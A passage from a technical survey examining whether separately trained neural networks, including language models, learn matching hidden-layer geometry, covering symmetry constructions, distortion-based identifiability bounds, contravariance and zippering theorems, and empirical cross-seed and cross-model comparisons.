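The uniqueness result also covers only networks related by the listed symmetries. Theiss and colleagues don't claim that these include every network with the same function, and they don't analyse changes that involve several hidden layers at once.

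## Whether the output layer constrains earlier residual-stream layers

In general, the output puts no exact constraint on the geometry of an early hidden layer. Cut the network at some hidden layer, so that f computes the layer's vector from the input and g computes everything after it. Then take any invertible map T and replace the two parts with

f′ = T ∘ f and g′ = g ∘ T⁻¹

The new network computes g(T⁻¹(T(f(x)))) = g(f(x)), so it gives the same output as the original on every input, but its hidden layer holds T(f(x)) instead of f(x). T doesn't have to be linear. For example, T(a, b) = (a, b + a²) is invertible because subtracting a² undoes it. It sends the collinear points (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0) to (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), which lie on a parabola, and no affine map can do this.

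### What a transformer's blocks can absorb

This construction requires the two parts of the network to absorb T and T⁻¹, and most maps don't fit into a transformer's blocks. A block adds its output F(h) to the vector h it receives. To apply T to the result, it would have to output T(h + F(h)) − h, working only from a normalised copy of h. The next block's skip connection passes on the altered vector, so that block would have to subtract the alteration. It would also have to undo T in its attention layer, which uses linear maps to compute queries, keys and values from the altered vectors. Later tokens use those keys and values, so cancelling T in the current token's output isn't enough. Applying the same rotation throughout the stream meets all these requirements, but a nonlinear map generally doesn't.

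If a network has two neighbouring spare blocks, which output zero, the residual stream between them can again change without changing the network's function. We can make the first block's MLP add a vector v(h) and the second block's MLP subtract it, so that the stream between them holds h + v(h) instead of h. A model with a finite vocabulary and context length produces only finitely many vectors h, so with enough hidden units the MLPs can produce almost any v, provided that vectors needing different corrections still point in different directions.

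The output also doesn't determine the length of the last residual vector, because the final RMSNorm removes that information. For example, it turns (3, 4) and (6, 8) into the same vector. Two networks with identical outputs can therefore have final residual vectors whose lengths differ by a different factor for each token, in which case no single linear map can convert one network's vectors into the other's.

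The directions of these vectors are more tightly constrained. If we move the final gains into the unembedding, all the normalised vectors have the same length. The output theorem relates the two models' normalised vectors by an invertible matrix A, so A must preserve their lengths. If the vectors are varied enough that a sphere is the only ellipsoid centred on the origin that passes through all of them, A must be a rotation or reflection. This is consistent with the earlier three-token example, where A changed the angle between two embeddings, because those embeddings had unequal lengths.

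Earlier in the stream, a vector's length matters because it affects how far an update turns the vector. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) point in the same direction, but adding (1, 0) to them gives (4, 4), at 45 degrees, and (7, 8), at about 49 degrees. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, notes that for any choice of positive factors, one per depth, some network computes the same function with its stream rescaled by those factors. If the factors differ between depths, however, that network needs an adjustable factor on its skip connections. Ordinary transformers don't have one, and their blocks can't fully compensate because they read only the normalised stream, which doesn't preserve a vector's length.

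### The same information in different coordinates

The output constrains what information a layer carries. At any depth, the later blocks compute the next-token probabilities from the stream vectors at all positions up to the current one. If two prompts of the same length lead to different probabilities, their vectors at that depth must differ in at least one position. The vectors at the current position can still be the same, because later attention can bring in information from earlier positions.

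Mazaheri found an example of this in Qwen3.6-27B, a language model with 64 layers. The prompts contained a passage and an instruction whose answer depended on the passage's language, which the passage didn't name. Mazaheri replaced the vector at the position where the model answers with one from a prompt in another language, then measured how visible the new language was a few layers later. The effect was concentrated in the middle layers. Replacing the vector at layer 39 had at least 17 times the effect of replacing it at any layer below them. The attention output at layer 39 accounted for 85 per cent of the effect there.

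These figures come from a measure that uses the logarithm of the language's rank among the vocabulary. A percentile measure, which barely distinguishes between high ranks, did not locate the peak. Mazaheri also cautions that a weak effect at an early layer doesn't prove the information is absent, since the layer may store it in a form that the replacement destroys or the readout misses. Still, an early vector at one position may not yet contain the information needed for the output there, in any form that later layers can use.

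None of this fixes the coordinates, because an invertible map keeps different vectors different. The line and the parabola above therefore carry the same information. Constraining the geometry requires an extra assumption about how the later layers use it.

### A bound based on how much later layers distort distances

Nelson and colleagues prove a theorem with an assumption of this kind. Suppose that every optimal training run gives the same output vector g(f(x)) on every input. Suppose also that for any two nearby points z and z′ in the hidden layer,

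‖z − z′‖ / (1 + L) ≤ ‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ (1 + L) ‖z − z′‖

With L = 0.1, for example, the later layers can stretch a short distance by at most 10 per cent and shrink it by at most 9 per cent. The hidden layer is then near-identifiable up to a rigid map, with an error of at most

ε = c_D · √(2L + L²) · Δ

Here Δ is the layer's diameter, the largest distance between any two of its vectors, and c_D is a constant that depends only on the number of dimensions D. The later layers must also be smooth and one-to-one, and the hidden vectors must fill a convex region, which contains the line segment between any two of its points.

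The proof starts from two optimal runs, (f, g) and (f′, g′). Their outputs are equal, so g(f(x)) = g′(f′(x)), and therefore

f′(x) = T(f(x)), where T = g′⁻¹ ∘ g

T is the map from the insert-and-undo construction, but L now limits how much it can change distances. Since g and g′⁻¹ each change short distances by at most a factor of 1 + L, T changes them by at most a factor of (1 + L)² = 1 + 2L + L². Convexity extends this limit to long distances, because we can split the straight line between two points into short steps and add them up. So no distance changes by more than (2L + L²)Δ. A 2001 theorem by Alestalo, Trotsenko and Väisälä shows that a map that almost preserves distances is close to a rigid map, which preserves them exactly.

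The square root enters in the last step because a small change in distances can allow a much larger displacement. If the midpoint of a straight rod from (0, 0) to (2, 0) moves up by 0.1, its distance to each end grows only from 1 to about 1.005.

Nelson and colleagues give a formula for c_D, which is about 18.8 in three dimensions. That gives the following bounds:

| L | √(2L + L²) | Error bound in three dimensions |
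|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.84 diameters |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 2.7 diameters |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 8.6 diameters |
| 1 | 1.73 | 33 diameters |

A bound of two diameters is uninformative because any two layers with the same diameter can meet it. If we shift one layer until the two agree on a single input, their vectors for every other input will be within two diameters of each other. Even in three dimensions, the bound falls below one diameter only when L is less than about 0.0014. Residual streams have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and c_D never decreases as dimensions are added. The theorem shows that hidden layers become rigid copies of each other as L approaches zero, but its bound is far too loose to use for realistic values of L.

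### The step to language models

Nelson and colleagues present the theorem as covering the earlier layers of GPT-style models. In a two-sentence proof, they argue that it applies because the penultimate layer is identifiable up to a linear map. But the theorem requires the outputs to agree exactly. If they agree only up to a linear map A, then T becomes g′⁻¹ ∘ A ∘ g, and any distortion in A adds to the distortion from the later layers.

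In the three-token example, the matrix A = [3 2; 1 1] stretches one direction by a factor of 3.9 and shrinks another by the same factor. If the layers between the hidden layer and the output embedding do nothing, so that L = 0, the theorem implies that the two hidden layers are rigid copies of each other, but they differ by A. The result for GPT-style models therefore also needs the assumption that A is close to a rotation.

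As shown above, a final RMSNorm can satisfy that assumption, but it violates another. The normalised output has one dimension fewer than the stream, so the later layers can't be one-to-one on a full-dimensional region of the stream's space, and no finite L satisfies the inequality there. Tokens are also a problem because they produce a finite set of hidden vectors, which isn't convex unless it has only one member. Attention mixes positions, so the output at one position also depends on the hidden vectors at other positions. We could concatenate the vectors at all positions, but this would make D much larger. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that hidden layers in language models agree, though they may still agree.

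Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition on L is hard to test and give no estimate of L for Pythia or any other large transformer. Instead they cite research on dynamical isometry, a state in which a network stretches small displacements by factors close to one in every direction. Residual connections, normalisation and weight decay all seem to push networks towards it. If all the stretching factors were within 5 per cent of one, L would be about 0.105, and the bound in three dimensions would be almost nine diameters. The factors would have to stay in that range at every point, not just on average.

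### Tests on autoencoders and pretrained models

Nelson and colleagues did measure L in small autoencoders trained on MNIST images of handwritten digits. Each autoencoder had a three-layer encoder, a two-dimensional hidden layer and a three-layer decoder. The weight matrices were orthogonal, so any distortion came from the nonlinearity, a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a leak α between 0 and 1. The decoder could change short distances by a factor of at most 1/α³, which is 1 for α = 1, about 1.4 for α = 0.9 and 8 for α = 0.5.

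They trained ten pairs of autoencoders at each of six leak values and excluded 11 of the 60 pairs for poor reconstruction. As the estimated L fell, the mismatch that remained after the best rigid map fell towards zero, roughly along a square-root curve like the one in the theorem. The same pattern appeared when they trained separate models for each digit.

This supports the predicted trend but doesn't test the size of the bound. The low end of the curve is also unsurprising, because at α = 1 the whole autoencoder is linear. The best it can do is project every image onto one best-fitting plane, so two runs should agree up to a rotation or reflection anyway. Reducing L also had a drawback, since the autoencoders with the least distortion reconstructed the images less well.

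Nelson and colleagues then compared pairs of pretrained Pythia-160M language models, ResNet-18 image classifiers, and masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in missing patches of an image. The table gives the average error left by the best map of each kind, as a fraction of the layer's diameter. The rigid maps could also rescale the whole layer by a single factor.

| Model pair | Layer compared | Signed permutation | Rigid | Linear |
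|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Penultimate | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Masked autoencoders, pair 1 | Patch embeddings, averaged | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Masked autoencoders, pair 2 | Patch embeddings, averaged | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 |
| ResNet-18 | Penultimate | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

The second column, which comes from the paper's appendix, shows that the Pythia and ResNet rows compare the layer that the output theorem already covers, so they provide no evidence about earlier layers. Only the masked autoencoders have a nonlinear decoder after the compared layer, and that decoder uses the separate patch embeddings, whereas the comparison uses their average. A rigid map between all the patch embeddings would carry over to the averages, but the averages could match even if the individual patches didn't.

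The autoencoder rows also fit a linear relation much better than the rigid one the theorem predicts for small L. In the first pair, the rigid map leaves three times as much error as the linear map. Part of the difference may be overfitting, since all the scores are in-sample and a linear map has more parameters. Whether an error of 0.150 for Pythia is small is also hard to judge, because a few unusual vectors can make the diameter much larger than the typical distance. The rigid map removes only about a third of the error left by a signed permutation.

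### Whether one map fits every depth

If two transformers differ only by a symmetry, one rotation aligns their residual streams at every depth, even if each model's use of the stream changes from layer to layer. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025), for instance, finds a large rotation at the first layer of language models, which turns the activations away from the directions that represent the current token and towards those that represent the next one. A rotated copy of such a model would make the same turn in its own coordinates, so the rotation that aligns the two models would be the same before and after that layer.

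The best evidence for a shared map comes from *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025), which uses a learned matching with one rotation for the entire stream. For six-layer vision transformers trained from different seeds, the matching reduced the loss barrier to 0.00 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, compared with 0.45 and 0.53 when only permutations of the stream's coordinates were allowed. For two small GPT-2-style models, the barrier fell from 4.35 without alignment to 0.41 with the rotation. As with Li and Shen's models, a low barrier doesn't show how closely the activations agree at each depth.

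McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, directly compared activations across nine seeds of Pythia-70m, using a separate rotation at each of seven points in the residual stream. McCann used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It was trained on the first seed and applied to the others. Without a rotation, the share of variance it reconstructed ranged from −2.11 to 0.75, where a negative score is worse than always guessing the mean. With a rotation, the share ranged from 0.85 to 0.99.

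McCann concludes that separately trained transformers compute the same function in randomly rotated coordinates. The reconstruction scores are weaker evidence for this than they look, because in a smaller two-layer model the same kind of autoencoder scored between 0.94 and 0.98 on random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. A rotation can therefore score highly by lining up the directions in which activations vary most, without matching the activations input by input.

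A stricter test measures whether each dictionary feature is active on the same tokens in both Pythia models. The average correlation rose from between 0.01 and 0.08 before the rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. Depending on the point in the stream, 15 to 51 per cent of features reached a correlation of 0.5. The rotation clearly accounts for some of the difference between the models, but a good deal remains. The remaining difference was greatest at the last point, just before the output, where one might expect the output theorem to help most.

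Other comparisons also find partial agreement in the middle layers. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) fits rotations between language models trained separately on different languages. At layer 8, the leftover error is 0.79 to 0.93 times the size of the target activations, but most of it lies outside the 50 directions in which those activations vary most. The paper argues that errors in these other directions may have little effect on the model's function, which is plausible, although a later layer with large weights could still amplify a direction with little variance. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tests function more directly by steering (adding a vector to a model's activations to change its output). Across language and image models, it finds that rotations between models recover 81 to 92 per cent of the steering effect of the best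 linear maps.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, reach a much more negative conclusion about the middle layers. They fitted linear maps from Qwen2.5-7B to Llama-3-8B at several depths, then decoded the mapped vectors with Llama's output head. On 100 multiple-choice questions, accuracy was 70 per cent at the last layer, 67 per cent one block earlier, and zero at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through. In the opposite direction, accuracy was 58 per cent at the last layer and zero at the other depths. But an output head is trained on last-layer vectors, so it might fail on Llama's own middle-layer vectors too. Feeding each mapped vector into Llama's next block would be a fairer test of whether the middle layers match.

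Gorbett and Jana fitted a new map at each depth, as McCann did, so neither paper tests whether a single map would work at every depth. Comparing the fitted matrices could be misleading, because a rotation is almost arbitrary in directions that the activations barely use. In McCann's two-layer model, the rotation fitted between two checkpoints of one training run was far from the identity at the input and much closer to it near the output. Yet a sparse autoencoder trained on the earlier checkpoint reconstructed 90 to 95 per cent of the later one's variance at every point without any rotation, so the directions that the activations mainly use had hardly changed. A better test would fit the rotation at one depth and measure how well it predicts activations at the others.

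## The argument that hard tasks and minimal networks force hidden layers to agree

Many ways to change a hidden layer without changing the output require spare capacity. For example, extra units can cancel each other, or blocks can add a vector to the residual stream and then remove it. A network that needs every unit for its task doesn't have the capacity for these changes. Some researchers therefore argue that hard tasks force the hidden layers of different networks to agree, even layers that the theorem about output embeddings doesn't cover.

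### The contravariance principle

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, proposed that the harder a task is, the fewer networks can do it, and called this the contravariance principle. They wanted to explain why networks trained to recognise objects come to resemble the primate visual system. In their example, many different networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a plain grey background, but far fewer can sort natural photographs into 1,000 classes.

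They define task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. They acknowledge that this makes the principle a tautology, but it still suggests that neuroscientists should study difficult, natural tasks, because a simplified task may have many very different solutions.

However, fewer solutions aren't necessarily more alike. If 98 out of 100 solutions fail a harder task, the remaining two could be the two that differ most. Cao and Yamins don't claim that any task has a unique solution, and they present the principle as a heuristic. Their argument also depended on network size from the start. In a footnote to *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, they write that shrinking the network also narrows the set of solutions, and that their approach should work best when networks are just large enough for the task.

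### Counting the axes a task requires

In 2026 Yamins and Nayebi turned the principle into theorems in *Contravariance Theory*. They study layers that apply an affine map and then a nonlinearity φ:

z_ℓ = W_ℓ h_(ℓ−1) + b_ℓ, and then h_ℓ = φ(z_ℓ)

Here φ is either ReLU or softplus, ln(1 + eᶻ), a smooth version of ReLU. The entries of z_ℓ are the layer's preactivations, and each one is an axis. The theorems concern alignment between preactivations.

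A ReLU axis is used if its preactivation is positive on some of the task's inputs and negative on others, and the next layer gives the unit a nonzero weight. If the preactivation never changes sign, the unit acts as a linear function or as zero, so the network makes no use of its nonlinearity. A softplus axis is used if its preactivation varies and its outgoing weights are not all zero. In addition, no two used softplus axes can be identical or exact opposites, and no group of them can have preactivations that add up to a constant when weighted by their outgoing weights.

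Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by m_ℓ(ε), the fewest axes that a network of the given architecture can use in layer ℓ and still reach a loss of ε or less.

This measure can be zero even for a task that seems hard. Suppose a ReLU network has hidden layers of equal width, and a network with one layer fewer could reach the same loss. If the shallower network is given an extra layer that copies the previous layer's activations, that layer adds no used axes, so m_ℓ(ε) is zero for it. For such an architecture, a task therefore requires used axes in every layer only at a loss that no shallower network of the same width can reach.

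### From linear alignment to axis alignment

The first theorem starts from two networks, A and B, that are linearly aligned at two adjacent layers. That is, one injective affine map takes A's preactivations to B's at layer ℓ, and another does so at layer ℓ + 1. An injective map never sends two different points to the same point. If the axes are used in both networks, each used axis of A at layer ℓ then matches a different axis of B. The match is exact for softplus and up to a nonzero scale factor for ReLU. Since A needs at least m_ℓ(ε) used axes to reach its loss,

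share of A's axes with a match ≥ m_ℓ(ε) / d_ℓ

where d_ℓ is the width of A's layer. If a task requires 600 used axes in a layer of 1,000 units, at least 60 per cent of the axes must match.

The proof for ReLU compares kinks. Suppose A's preactivations are (z₁, z₂) and B's are (z₁ + z₂, z₁ − z₂), so the networks are linearly aligned at this layer. Hold z₂ at 1 and increase z₁ from −2 to 2. A's ReLUs produce a kink at z₁ = 0, while B's produce kinks at −1 and 1. The preactivations at the next layer are weighted sums of the ReLU outputs, so they bend at the same points. An injective affine map can change the size of a kink but can't move or remove it, so no such map can relate the two networks at the next layer. For linear alignment to hold at both layers, the kinks must coincide, so the axes must match.

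Trained networks are never exactly aligned, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove an approximate version. If the errors in linear alignment at both layers shrink to zero during training, all the axes the task requires eventually match to any chosen accuracy short of perfection. The proof shows that a suitable constant exists but doesn't give its value, so we can't use it to calculate how small the errors have to be.

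### Different seeds of AlexNet

The second theorem is named after an experiment by Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*. They trained copies of AlexNet, an image network, with different seeds for the initial weights and the order of the data. The copies used softplus units with added noise and learned from 64 × 64 pixel images without labels. They then recorded each copy's responses to 10,000 ImageNet pictures, used 80 per cent of the pictures to fit maps between the copies' responses, and tested the maps on the rest.

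Linear regression between the copies fitted the preactivations closely at every layer, but fitted the activations after the nonlinearity only moderately, especially in the middle layers. Thobani and colleagues call this alternation "zippering". They predicted the activations much better by undoing the softplus, applying a linear map and then reapplying the softplus. A seven-layer network trained on a million response patterns did not do substantially better, so this simple map may be close to the best possible. Matching individual units gave the worst predictions.

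Yamins and Nayebi interpret the divergence after each nonlinearity as a sign that the axes are used, which is hard to reconcile with their first theorem. If two softplus networks were linearly aligned at every layer's preactivations and used all their axes, each preactivation in one network would equal a preactivation in the other. Applying softplus would keep them equal, so both linear regression and unit matching should also work perfectly after the nonlinearity. These AlexNets must therefore not fully meet the theorem's assumptions. Perhaps their linear alignment isn't close enough, or many of their units are redundant.

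Redundancy alone could produce the same pattern. Because softplus(z) − softplus(−z) = z, two units with opposite preactivations can pass a signal through a layer unchanged. One network could pass on z₁ and z₂ through four units with preactivations ±z₁ and ±z₂, and another could use four units with preactivations ±(z₁ + z₂) and ±(z₁ − z₂). The two networks' preactivations would be linearly related at this layer and at the next, but the softplus outputs in between would not be. The theorem excludes this case because opposite pairs don't count as used under its definition. The AlexNet results are good evidence that preactivations agree linearly across seeds, but they don't show that the networks have the minimal, axis-aligned layers the theory describes.

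### Working backwards from the last layer

The first theorem assumes that the networks agree at two adjacent layers. The second, the zippering theorem, assumes agreement only at the last layer compared. Two networks with identical output probabilities meet this condition, because their logits are equal when measured relative to one reference output.

The proof moves back one layer at a time. Write the preactivations of layer r + 1 as a function of the network's input x:

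z_(r+1)(x) = b + Σⱼ vⱼ φ(gⱼ(x))

Here gⱼ(x) is the preactivation of unit j in layer r, and vⱼ is the list of its outgoing weights. If the two networks agree at layer r + 1, their sums describe the same function. If the sums must also have the same terms, the networks agree unit by unit at layer r, and the argument can continue from there.

In a ReLU network, each unit's kink changes the slope of the sum. If no other unit in its network has a kink in the same place, some unit in the other network must produce the same change. A deep unit's kink consists of many flat pieces, one for each region where the earlier layers act linearly. Yamins and Nayebi have to assume that all the pieces from one unit match pieces from a single unit in the other network, and that together they determine the unit's whole preactivation up to sign and scale.

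For softplus, the proof uses complex inputs, much as Fefferman did for tanh networks. Each term has singularities where e^(gⱼ(x)) = −1. Following the sum once around one of these singularities changes its value by 2πi·vⱼ, so the other network must have a matching singularity.

The theorem requires every layer involved to be minimal, which here means three things:

- Every unit has nonzero outgoing weights and produces a kink or singularity that it shares with no other unit in the layer.
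- No two units have preactivations that are equal or opposite, or, for ReLU, proportional.
- No group of units has preactivations that add up to a constant when weighted by their outgoing weights.

This differs from Sussmann's condition, which concerns only the number of hidden units.

Even when both layers are minimal, coincidences can make it hard to tell units apart. For example, 1 + Z³ = (1 + Z)(1 − Z + Z²), so with Z = eᵍ, every singularity of softplus(g) is also a singularity of softplus(3g). A shared singularity then doesn't show whether the preactivation is g or 3g. Such a coincidence requires the weights to satisfy an exact equation, and the set of weights that do has measure zero, just as a line has no area in a plane. Yamins and Nayebi call the set of weights where zippering can fail the exceptional set, and prove that it has measure zero under some further conditions. The most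 important are that certain derivative matrices have full rank, and that no full-dimensional family of coincidences lies entirely among the cases where the method fails to identify units.

"Measure zero" also applies only within families of networks that contain minimal ones. Networks that are not minimal can occupy a positive volume of weight space. For example, Grillo and Montúfar found an open set of non-identifiable ReLU networks. These networks are not minimal because two units in each are always on and so produce no kink. The theorem therefore excludes more than a measure-zero set of weight settings, even for a fixed architecture.

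### How errors grow on the way back

For networks that agree only approximately at the last layer, s, Yamins and Nayebi prove a bound on the share of axes that match at an earlier layer r:

share of axes matched ≥ 1 − e² · (L_r · L_(r+1) ⋯ L_(s−1))² / ((1 − θ)² · d)

Here e is the root-mean-square error at the last layer, d is the width of layer r, and θ is the required quality of a match, where 1 is perfect. Each factor L limits how much the error can grow with each step back. This is the ReLU version, with every preactivation scaled to a root mean square of 1. The softplus version has an extra factor in the denominator, which weakens the bound if some preactivations barely vary.

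Take ten steps back, a width of 1,000, an error of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.9, with the same L at every step:

| Error factor per layer | Share of axes guaranteed to match |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 99.9% |
| 1.1 | 99.3% |
| 1.2 | 96.2% |
| 1.3 | 81% |
| 1.4 | 16% |
| 1.5 | No guarantee |

Every axis that misses the threshold adds at least (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 to the squared error. With a factor of 1.1, the squared error grows from 0.01 to about 0.067, so at most six axes can miss the threshold. With a factor of 1.5, it grows to about 33, which is enough for all 1,000 axes to miss it.

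Yamins and Nayebi don't calculate L for any real network. The bound holds only if the error at each step stays below a limit that they don't calculate either.

We have reason to expect L to be large, because it depends on the change in a layer that least affects the layer above. Suppose one unit's outgoing weights form a vector of length 0.01. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so changing this unit's preactivation by 0.1 changes the next layer by at most 0.001. L must then be at least 100 for that layer. Even if every other factor were 1, the bound would be 1 − 100/10 = −9, which guarantees nothing, even though only one unit in that layer is poorly constrained.

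### Transformers

For transformers, Yamins and Nayebi conclude that how closely two minimal networks must agree depends on the part of the network. The hidden axes inside an MLP are privileged, meaning that both networks must share them. Attention heads must also match as whole heads, up to changes to the queries, keys and values that leave a head's output the same. Agreement also spreads back along the residual stream, but only up to affine maps, which is consistent with the freedom to rotate the whole stream.

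The distinction affects where researchers should look for shared axes. Kapoor and colleagues reported in 2025 that vision transformers did not seem to have privileged axes. Yamins and Nayebi reply that tests on the residual stream would miss them, and that matching units inside the MLPs should find them. Researchers can test this prediction on existing models.

The theory is harder to apply to language models because the kink argument, like the weight-recovery theorems, needs inputs that vary continuously, which language models don't have.

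### The dispute over overparameterised networks

Theiss and colleagues object that the contravariance principle can fail in overparameterised networks. Their results on hidden geometry show that redundant units can drastically change a layer's similarity matrix without changing the network's function. They add that developers arguably use larger models for more complex tasks. If model size keeps pace with task difficulty, the range of possible implementations need not narrow. They conclude that the principle can't explain similar representations without a further constraint, such as a preference for small weights.

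Yamins and Nayebi reply that the number of axes a task requires should be compared with the width of the layer, not with the total number of parameters. A network can have many redundant parameters and still use most of the axes in each layer. They expect the ratio of required axes to layer width, m_ℓ/d_ℓ, to be moderate or high in real networks. A standard vision transformer, for example, has only 768 embedding dimensions and 3,072 units in each MLP. They also point out that larger language models keep reaching lower losses, which suggests that the extra capacity is useful.

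The reply is right that parameter counts are a poor guide, but the evidence for a high ratio is indirect. Scaling results show what training achieves with networks of different sizes, whereas m_ℓ(ε) is a minimum over all possible weights, including ones that training would never find. It could therefore be much smaller than the number of axes a trained network uses. Yamins and Nayebi accept that estimating the ratio will take experiments, such as pruning units or retraining with narrower layers.

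It may be more useful to count the axes that two trained networks use. The first theorem matches all these axes, whether or not the task requires them. The argument would then no longer depend on task difficulty, but one could check its assumptions directly.

Some evidence suggests that difficulty matters in practice. Yamins and Nayebi cite work by Huang and colleagues (2025) on recurrent networks, which process inputs step by step. Harder tasks made the networks' internal dynamics more similar across seeds, even as their weights became more different.

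The mathematical results on the two sides are compatible. Yamins and Nayebi remove redundant units and compare only the rest, while Theiss and colleagues show how much the redundant units can affect the geometry. Similarity matrices can differ even when the axes align completely, because extra copies of a unit add to the matrix without adding a new axis. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge this and propose corrections to RSA and CKA that remove the effect of such copies. Their suggestion that the choice of similarity measure hardly matters for hard tasks therefore doesn't apply to uncorrected RSA and CKA.

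### Whether training avoids the exceptional set

A measure-zero set is safe to ignore if weights are drawn at random from a smooth distribution, but training doesn't choose weights that way. Yamins and Nayebi recognise this. They see no immediate reason why training would favour the exceptional set, but they leave the question to future work.

The measure-zero result gives little support for that claim, though it may be true, because the weights that solve a task exactly often have measure zero too. In the earlier model y = a · b · x, the settings with ab = 6 form a curve in the plane of all settings. A property that holds almost everywhere in the plane could still fail everywhere on that curve. To cover trained networks, one would have to prove that the exceptional set is also negligible among the solutions.

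Training can also favour exact relations that random weights would almost never satisfy. Weight decay, for instance, pushes the incoming and outgoing weights of a ReLU unit towards equal size. This relation doesn't interfere with zippering, but others might. For example, the GELU autoencoders trained by Shahverdi and colleagues may have learned pairs of units with opposite incoming weights, which minimality rules out.

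Networks near the exceptional set are also a problem. The derivative matrix behind L loses rank on part of that set, so L grows without limit as the weights approach that part. The region where L is too large for a useful guarantee has positive volume and could be a sizeable part of weight space. Measuring L in pairs of trained networks would show whether they fall in that region.

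## How similar hidden layers and circuits are across trained models

Researchers can also compare trained networks directly, without first proving that they must agree. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) compared several image networks and found that only some features appeared reliably in all of them. Groups of units often spanned the same low-dimensional subspace in different networks, but the individual units represented different directions in it.

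In 2017 Raghu and colleagues introduced a better measure, SVCCA, which reduces each layer to its main directions of variation before applying CCA. They used it to show that early layers settle first during training. In 2019 Kornblith and colleagues used another, CKA, to show that when two networks have the same design, a layer in one is usually most similar to the corresponding layer in the other. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes a later comparison, which found that networks trained with and without labels have very similar middle layers but different final ones. The output theorem doesn't apply to two such networks because their outputs differ.

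### Vision networks

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, compared copies of four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet from different seeds. They took each channel's activation at the centre of the image and fitted a linear map, a rotation and a reordering of units to predict one copy's activations from another's. They scored each map by the correlation between predicted and actual activations on held-out images.

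Agreement between the copies fell with depth. Rotations scored almost as well as linear maps, so the copies shared most of their geometry as well as their information. Untrained copies also agreed somewhat, especially in the early layers, but training raised the average rotation score by 145 per cent in the first half of the network and 494 per cent in the second.

Reordering the units scored lower but well above chance. To test whether the unit axes mattered, Kapoor and colleagues applied a random rotation to one copy's activations and matched the units again. If the axes were arbitrary, the rotation would not change the scores. The table gives the lowest and highest scores across layers.

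| Network | Original axes | After random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.20 to 0.72 | 0.15 to 0.58 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.23 to 0.79 | 0.14 to 0.74 |
| VGG-16 | 0.29 to 0.75 | 0.18 to 0.60 |
| VGG-19 | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.17 to 0.56 |

In vision transformers, the rotation made no measurable difference, as one would expect for vectors taken from the residual stream.

The output theorem applies to only one of these layers, the output embedding, and agreement was weakest towards that end of the network. This is consistent with the theorem, because equally accurate classifiers can give different probabilities. ResNet-50 and the VGG networks also don't meet the diversity condition, because their output embeddings have 2,048 and 4,096 dimensions and ImageNet has only 1,000 classes.

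Kapoor and colleagues repeated the comparison on 17 sets of altered images, such as pictures redrawn in another style. The early layers agreed about as well as before, but the later layers diverged, especially on the datasets where accuracy was lowest. Two networks that make many mistakes probably disagree more in their outputs, so this pattern is compatible with the theorem.

### Language models at matching depths

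The broadest comparison of hidden layers across language models is *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025), which covers 24 open-weight models from five developers, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Wolfram and Schein recorded each layer's last-token activations for 2,048 web texts. For each text, they found its ten nearest neighbours, the other texts whose activations pointed in the most similar directions. Mutual nearest-neighbour agreement between two layers is the average share of these ten neighbours that the layers have in common. Two unrelated layers would score about 0.005.

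For a text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of their ten neighbours, many of which ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six, but these were different texts with no obvious common feature. Llama's layers 10 and 30 had no neighbours in common.

In every pair of models, layers at similar relative depths agreed more than layers at different relative depths, and the difference remained significant (p < 0.005 for every pair) after correcting for the similarity of neighbouring layers. Middle layers agreed about as well as early and late ones. The early layers of the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B matched those of the 32-layer Mistral-7B almost one to one, while many of the larger model's middle layers corresponded to a few in the smaller one.

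The result depends on the inputs. When one model was given English book passages and the other German translations, the pattern was weak and appeared mainly in the middle layers. The ordinary and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B had similar layers at every depth on web text, but their later layers were much less similar on prompts that contained instructions.

The output theorem doesn't apply to most of these pairs, because their tokens and output probabilities differ. Even if two models met all its conditions, it wouldn't guarantee a high neighbour score for their output embeddings, because a linear map can change which vectors are closest. For example, (1, 1) is closer in direction to (1, 3) than to (1, 0). If we multiply every first coordinate by 10, the vectors become (10, 1), (10, 3) and (10, 0), and (10, 1) is now closer in direction to (10, 0).

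Copies of one language model that differ only in their seeds come closer to meeting the theorem's conditions. Kapoor and colleagues compared copies of Pythia-160M, the model for which Nelson and colleagues found only moderate errors after the best rigid map. Rotations again did nearly as well as linear maps, and agreement was high in all layers. It peaked after 8 to 10 billion training tokens and then stayed level or fell slightly, even though the models' predictions kept improving up to 300 billion tokens. The models' outputs may have become more alike over that period without the hidden layers doing so, but Kapoor and colleagues didn't measure how similar the outputs were. They acknowledge that a more sensitive measure might still find a change in the hidden layers.

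### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks grow and learn from more data, their representations converge on a common model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. In their best-known test, they gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models, then measured how much each item's nearest neighbours overlapped between the two kinds of model. The overlap was greater for better language models.

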